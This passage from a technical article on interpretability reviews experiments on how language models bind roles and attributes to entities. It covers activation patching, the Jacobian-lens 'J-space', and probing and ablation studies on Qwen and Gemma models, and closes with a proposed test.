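For questions about order, the slot matters. Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model who came after Alice in a list where the right answer was Bob. They replaced the activations at Bob's sentence with those from a list in which Carol came before Bob, and those at David's sentence with activations from a list in which Alice came before David. This shifted the model's answer from Bob towards David. Most of the effect came from the keys, the vectors that attention compares with a query to find relevant tokens. The model thus seems to attend to the token where the previous character is Alice.

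The slot also affects whether the model reports that two neighbours have opposite traits. Bogdan and Lindsey subtracted the average vector for "the previous character is tall" at the word "cool" and added the one for "the previous character is uncool". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering the opposite way made it less likely. The effect appeared only when they steered the input to the MLP layers, which process each token separately and nonlinearly. This fits the earlier proof about "the same colour", since a conflict also depends on how two traits combine.

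For simple recall, the slot has almost no effect. When the question was whether anyone in the list was tall, patching "tall" into Alice's own tokens made "yes" more likely, but patching it into the copy at Bob's tokens had almost no effect, even though the probe can decode that copy. When the question was which character was tall, again only patches to the characters' own tokens changed the answer.

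The naming test has a weakness, because the original tokens still contained the right information and the model may rely on them when they conflict with the copy. The presence test avoids this problem because "tall" appeared in the list only in the patched copy. The model still did not report it.

A probe can read a direction for "the previous character is tall", but steering along an estimate of that direction changes only some answers. A successful edit in one task therefore doesn't establish the steering claim in general. This problem didn't arise for the Othello edits because the Othello model has only one task, predicting legal moves.

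### Two bindings on one token

Copies like these matter most when a sentence pushes the model to store two bindings in the same place. Bogdan and Lindsey used sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks" and had the model complete a statement about what one person prepares or consumes.

If "food" and "drinks" were each represented by an unordered sum of the concepts that belong with them, both sums would include Alice, prepares, Bob and consumes, which is an example of the superposition catastrophe in ordinary English.

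Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Larger open models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also made frequent mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Newer models have come out since, so these results don't describe the best current models. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that even 75% accuracy isn't success, because a model could reach it by storing one binding per object and guessing the other.

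Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, and all did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person's name can hold its own binding. So the difficulty seems to come from putting two bindings on one token. But sentences in which two verbs share a later object are fairly rare, and unfamiliar grammar might explain part of the gap. The models also had to answer immediately, while a model that could reason in writing first could split the sentence into separate facts.

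Nobody outside the companies that built the two most successful models can inspect their activations, so their method is unknown. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three possibilities. A model might give "Alice prepares" its own vector, as an atomic pair code or a tensor product would. It might put "Alice" and "prepares" in one slot and "Bob" and "consumes" in another. Or it might avoid the problem by storing one binding at the object and the other at the following full stop.

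### A subspace made of vocabulary words

A different line of work asks whether role information is present in the part of the activation that is closest to words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, assign one vector to every token in a model's vocabulary. They measure how a small change in a middle layer's activation affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones, and average this effect over a thousand prompts. The average is a matrix J. If γ(y) is the model's output vector for the word y, the vector for y in the middle layer is

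Jᵀγ(y)

Adding this vector makes the model more likely, on average, to produce y at some later point. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian matrix of first derivatives. The J-space consists of all sums of a few of these vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. It isn't an ordinary subspace such as a plane, because the vocabulary has more words than the activation has dimensions, and the vectors together may span the whole space.

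The J-space is small but has a strong effect on what models say. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 6% to 7% of the variance in Claude models' concept vectors was in the J-space. They also asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and tried to swap it for another. Swapping the J-space part worked in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest worked in 5%.

Each word has the same J-space vector whatever its role, so a sentence's J-space representation is close to the plain sum that fails to distinguish the two scenes. The representations of "The doctor treated the nurse" and its reverse can differ only in how strongly each word is present, or in whether extra words such as "passive" appear. Gurnee and colleagues note that finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how these concepts fit together, and they leave open whether the model adds more structure.

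*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Its 2,400 sentences use three pairs of nouns (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) in four grammatical constructions. A noun can be the agent, who acts, or the patient, who is acted on, and each role occurs equally often in first and second position. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes for role at the end of the sentence, where chance is 0.5.

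| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| The activation without its J-space part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| A random subspace with 16 dimensions | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| The J-space part, with 16 word vectors | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The full activation thus has a direction for "the doctor is the agent", as the slot-by-slot reading requires, but that direction lies almost entirely outside the J-space.

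Dawlah and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe on the J-space, because a binding might be readable only as a product. At the noun's token, the probe scored 0.522 on Qwen3.6-27B and 0.449 on Gemma-3-12B, no better than guessing. But it used only 2,048 random products of two entries. An activation in Qwen3.6-27B has 5,120 entries, which gives about 13 million possible products, so the probe used roughly one in 6,400 of them and could easily have missed a quadratic code.

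### Does "is the agent" have one direction?

A probe that works on sentences about doctors and nurses may depend on those words. Dawlah and colleagues therefore trained probes on two pairs of nouns and tested them on the third. The probe on the full activation at the end of the sentence scored 0.283, far below chance.

At first sight, this suggests that there is no general direction for being the agent. But a tensor product code doesn't predict transfer here. With the doctor as agent, the table is doctor ⊗ agent + nurse ⊗ patient. In the reverse case it is nurse ⊗ agent + doctor ⊗ patient. The difference between the two is

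(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient)

For the third pair, the direction is (driver − passenger) ⊗ (agent − patient). By the identity for similarities, a probe along one of these directions transfers to the other only to the extent that doctor − nurse resembles driver − passenger. If those differences are perpendicular, the probe performs at chance, even though all three pairs use the same two role vectors.

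The question is also poorly defined for a new pair, because nothing at the full stop indicates whether the probe should report the driver's role or the passenger's. If the label always refers to the same noun in a pair, as the high accuracy within pairs implies, labelling the other noun's role would have changed the score from 0.283 to 0.717.

Dawlah and colleagues attribute the result to the probing setup, because every part of the activation they tested fell below chance, including parts that gave nearly perfect accuracy within pairs. The J-space accuracy was also 0.320 in all three models, which is unlikely unless something in the sentences or the scoring determined the result.

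The noun's own token is a better place to test for a common direction, because the probe only has to classify whether that noun is the agent. Accuracy on new pairs was 0.594 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.644 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.601 for Gemma-3-27B-IT. Dawlah and colleagues take this as evidence for a role axis that doesn't depend on the noun.

These scores are better than they look. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" both begin with "The doctor", and a language model computes a token's activation only from the text up to that token. The activation at "doctor" is therefore identical in both sentences, so no probe can predict the doctor's role from it. If the same is true of the other constructions, a perfect probe would be right about all nouns in second position and half of those in first position, for a total score of 75%. In that case, the observed scores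 achieve between 38% and 58% of the possible improvement over guessing.

The probes also had only four nouns to learn from. On Qwen3.6-27B, a probe restricted to a random subspace scored 0.713 on new pairs, while a probe on the full activation scored 0.594. The full activation contains everything in the subspace, so the lower score must come from the probe's training. With more dimensions available, the probe probably relied on details of the four training nouns. If the noun vectors in a tensor product code are linearly independent, there is a direction for "is the agent" that works for every noun, but a probe would need examples of many nouns to find it.

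So weak transfer doesn't rule out a common direction for agents, and the above-chance scores suggest there may be one. But a probe could also score above chance if it responded to traces of a nearby word such as "by". With only three pairs, the results may also depend heavily on the choice of nouns.

### Why the steering result is hard to interpret

Dawlah and colleagues then added vectors to the activation at one token and one layer. For each noun, they scored the noun and its partner as answers to a question such as "Who treated someone?" and used the average gradient of the difference between the two scores. This is the direction that raises the noun's score fastest relative to its partner's. On Gemma-3-12B, pushing along it raised the log-odds of the noun by 0.94, pushing the other way lowered them by 0.99, and a push in a random direction changed them by 0.01.

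To test whether the push affected the binding as well as the answer, they measured the gap in log-odds between sentences where the noun is the agent and sentences where it is the patient, before and after each push. They reasoned that pushing in either direction should shrink this gap if the push acts on the binding. The gap hardly changed on Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-3-12B. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push changed their binding score by −0.18, but using the vector for a noun that wasn't in the sentence changed it by −0.22. They conclude that the J-space affects a model's answers about roles and not the binding itself.

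Their binding score can't support that conclusion, because it would also be zero for a perfectly linear binding code. In the earlier example, adding red ⊗ X raises the readout for "X is red" from 0 to 1 when X is blue, and from 1 to 2 when X is already red. The readouts for the two scenes differ by 1 both before and after the addition, so the score is zero. For the score to be positive, the same addition must raise the readout less when the noun already has the role, and that doesn't follow from the steering claim.

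The choice of direction is also a problem, because Dawlah and colleagues averaged the gradients over sentences in both roles, and the result may just be a direction for answering "doctor". They also tried the difference between average activations for agents and patients, but the directions computed at the end of the sentence varied too much between samples to pass the team's own stability threshold.

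Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that their check on the strength of the edits also failed. Swapping the J-space vectors of two nouns should have made the model answer with the other noun, but it changed that noun's probability by less than 0.005 in all three models, and they required 0.05. Gurnee and colleagues made their successful swaps at every token, whereas Dawlah and colleagues edited one token in one layer. The rest of the sentence may have kept enough information for the model to answer as before.

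### An ablation that hurt one model

In their ablation, Dawlah and colleagues removed each sentence's ten most active word vectors. They measured the share of its margin that the model lost on questions about roles, then subtracted the share it lost on questions about which person fits a given profession. They call this difference the binding-specific deficit.

| Model and token | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit | Deficit, random subspace |
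|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, noun | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B, noun | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT, noun | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT, end of sentence | 0.990 | 0.991 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Only the result at the noun in Gemma-3-27B-IT counts as a clear effect. It appeared again with two other versions of the lens, which gave deficits of 0.299 and 0.280. The similar figure for Gemma-3-12B doesn't count, because the two kinds of question weren't equally difficult for that model before the ablation, and its accuracy on professions fell as well. Gemma-3-27B-IT is the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, so it isn't clear whether the effect depends on that training or on the model's size.

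Dawlah and colleagues removed vectors for words, and the model lost bindings with little loss of concepts. A tensor product predicts a similar pattern for a different intervention, removing the difference between two role vectors. When the noun comes first, its token can't yet contain its role, so the damage probably arises later, when the model uses the noun's activation to work out who did what. Role accuracy fell to 74%, about what the model would score by guessing on half of the sentences, so separate results for nouns in first and second position would help to explain the drop.

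A tensor product predicts that the number of dimensions to remove levels off as researchers add nouns. The ablation doesn't test this either, because it chooses ten new vectors for every sentence. A test would remove the same subspace from every sentence and vary its size. The closest existing result is from Feng and Steinhardt, who erased the difference between two binding tags. The model could then only guess which name went with which country, though the names and countries themselves remained intact.

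### The missing experiment

A proper test would take many nouns and estimate, for each one, the average difference between activations where it is the agent and where it is the patient. These averages estimate write directions, so they avoid the problem with probe weights. Researchers would measure the activations at a token after the verb, where the role is settled, and find the smallest subspace that contains most of the differences for half of the nouns. They would then remove that subspace while the model processes sentences about the other half.

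If the model uses a tensor product with a limited number of noun dimensions, this ablation should also erase the roles of the unseen nouns, though the model should still be able to identify the people in the sentence. If it uses an atomic pair code, the unseen nouns should keep their roles. Removing the difference for a single noun would also be a useful test, since in a tensor product it should affect other nouns only in proportion to their similarity to that noun. If the model instead adds the same role vector to every noun, removing that one direction would erase all their roles.

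*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) already uses part of this design for binding tags. It estimates the tag vectors from half of the entities and tests them on the other half, but it swaps the tags instead of removing them.

The ablation would have to cover every token and layer from which the model can recover the role, because the results from Qwen3-32B show that a model may keep a readable copy of the role in one place and use another to answer. Dawlah and colleagues suggest a suitable check on the ablation's strength, inserting the activation from the sentence with the roles reversed. If that doesn't change the answer, the edit is in the wrong place, and finding no effect from an ablation there would not be evidence about how the model binds.
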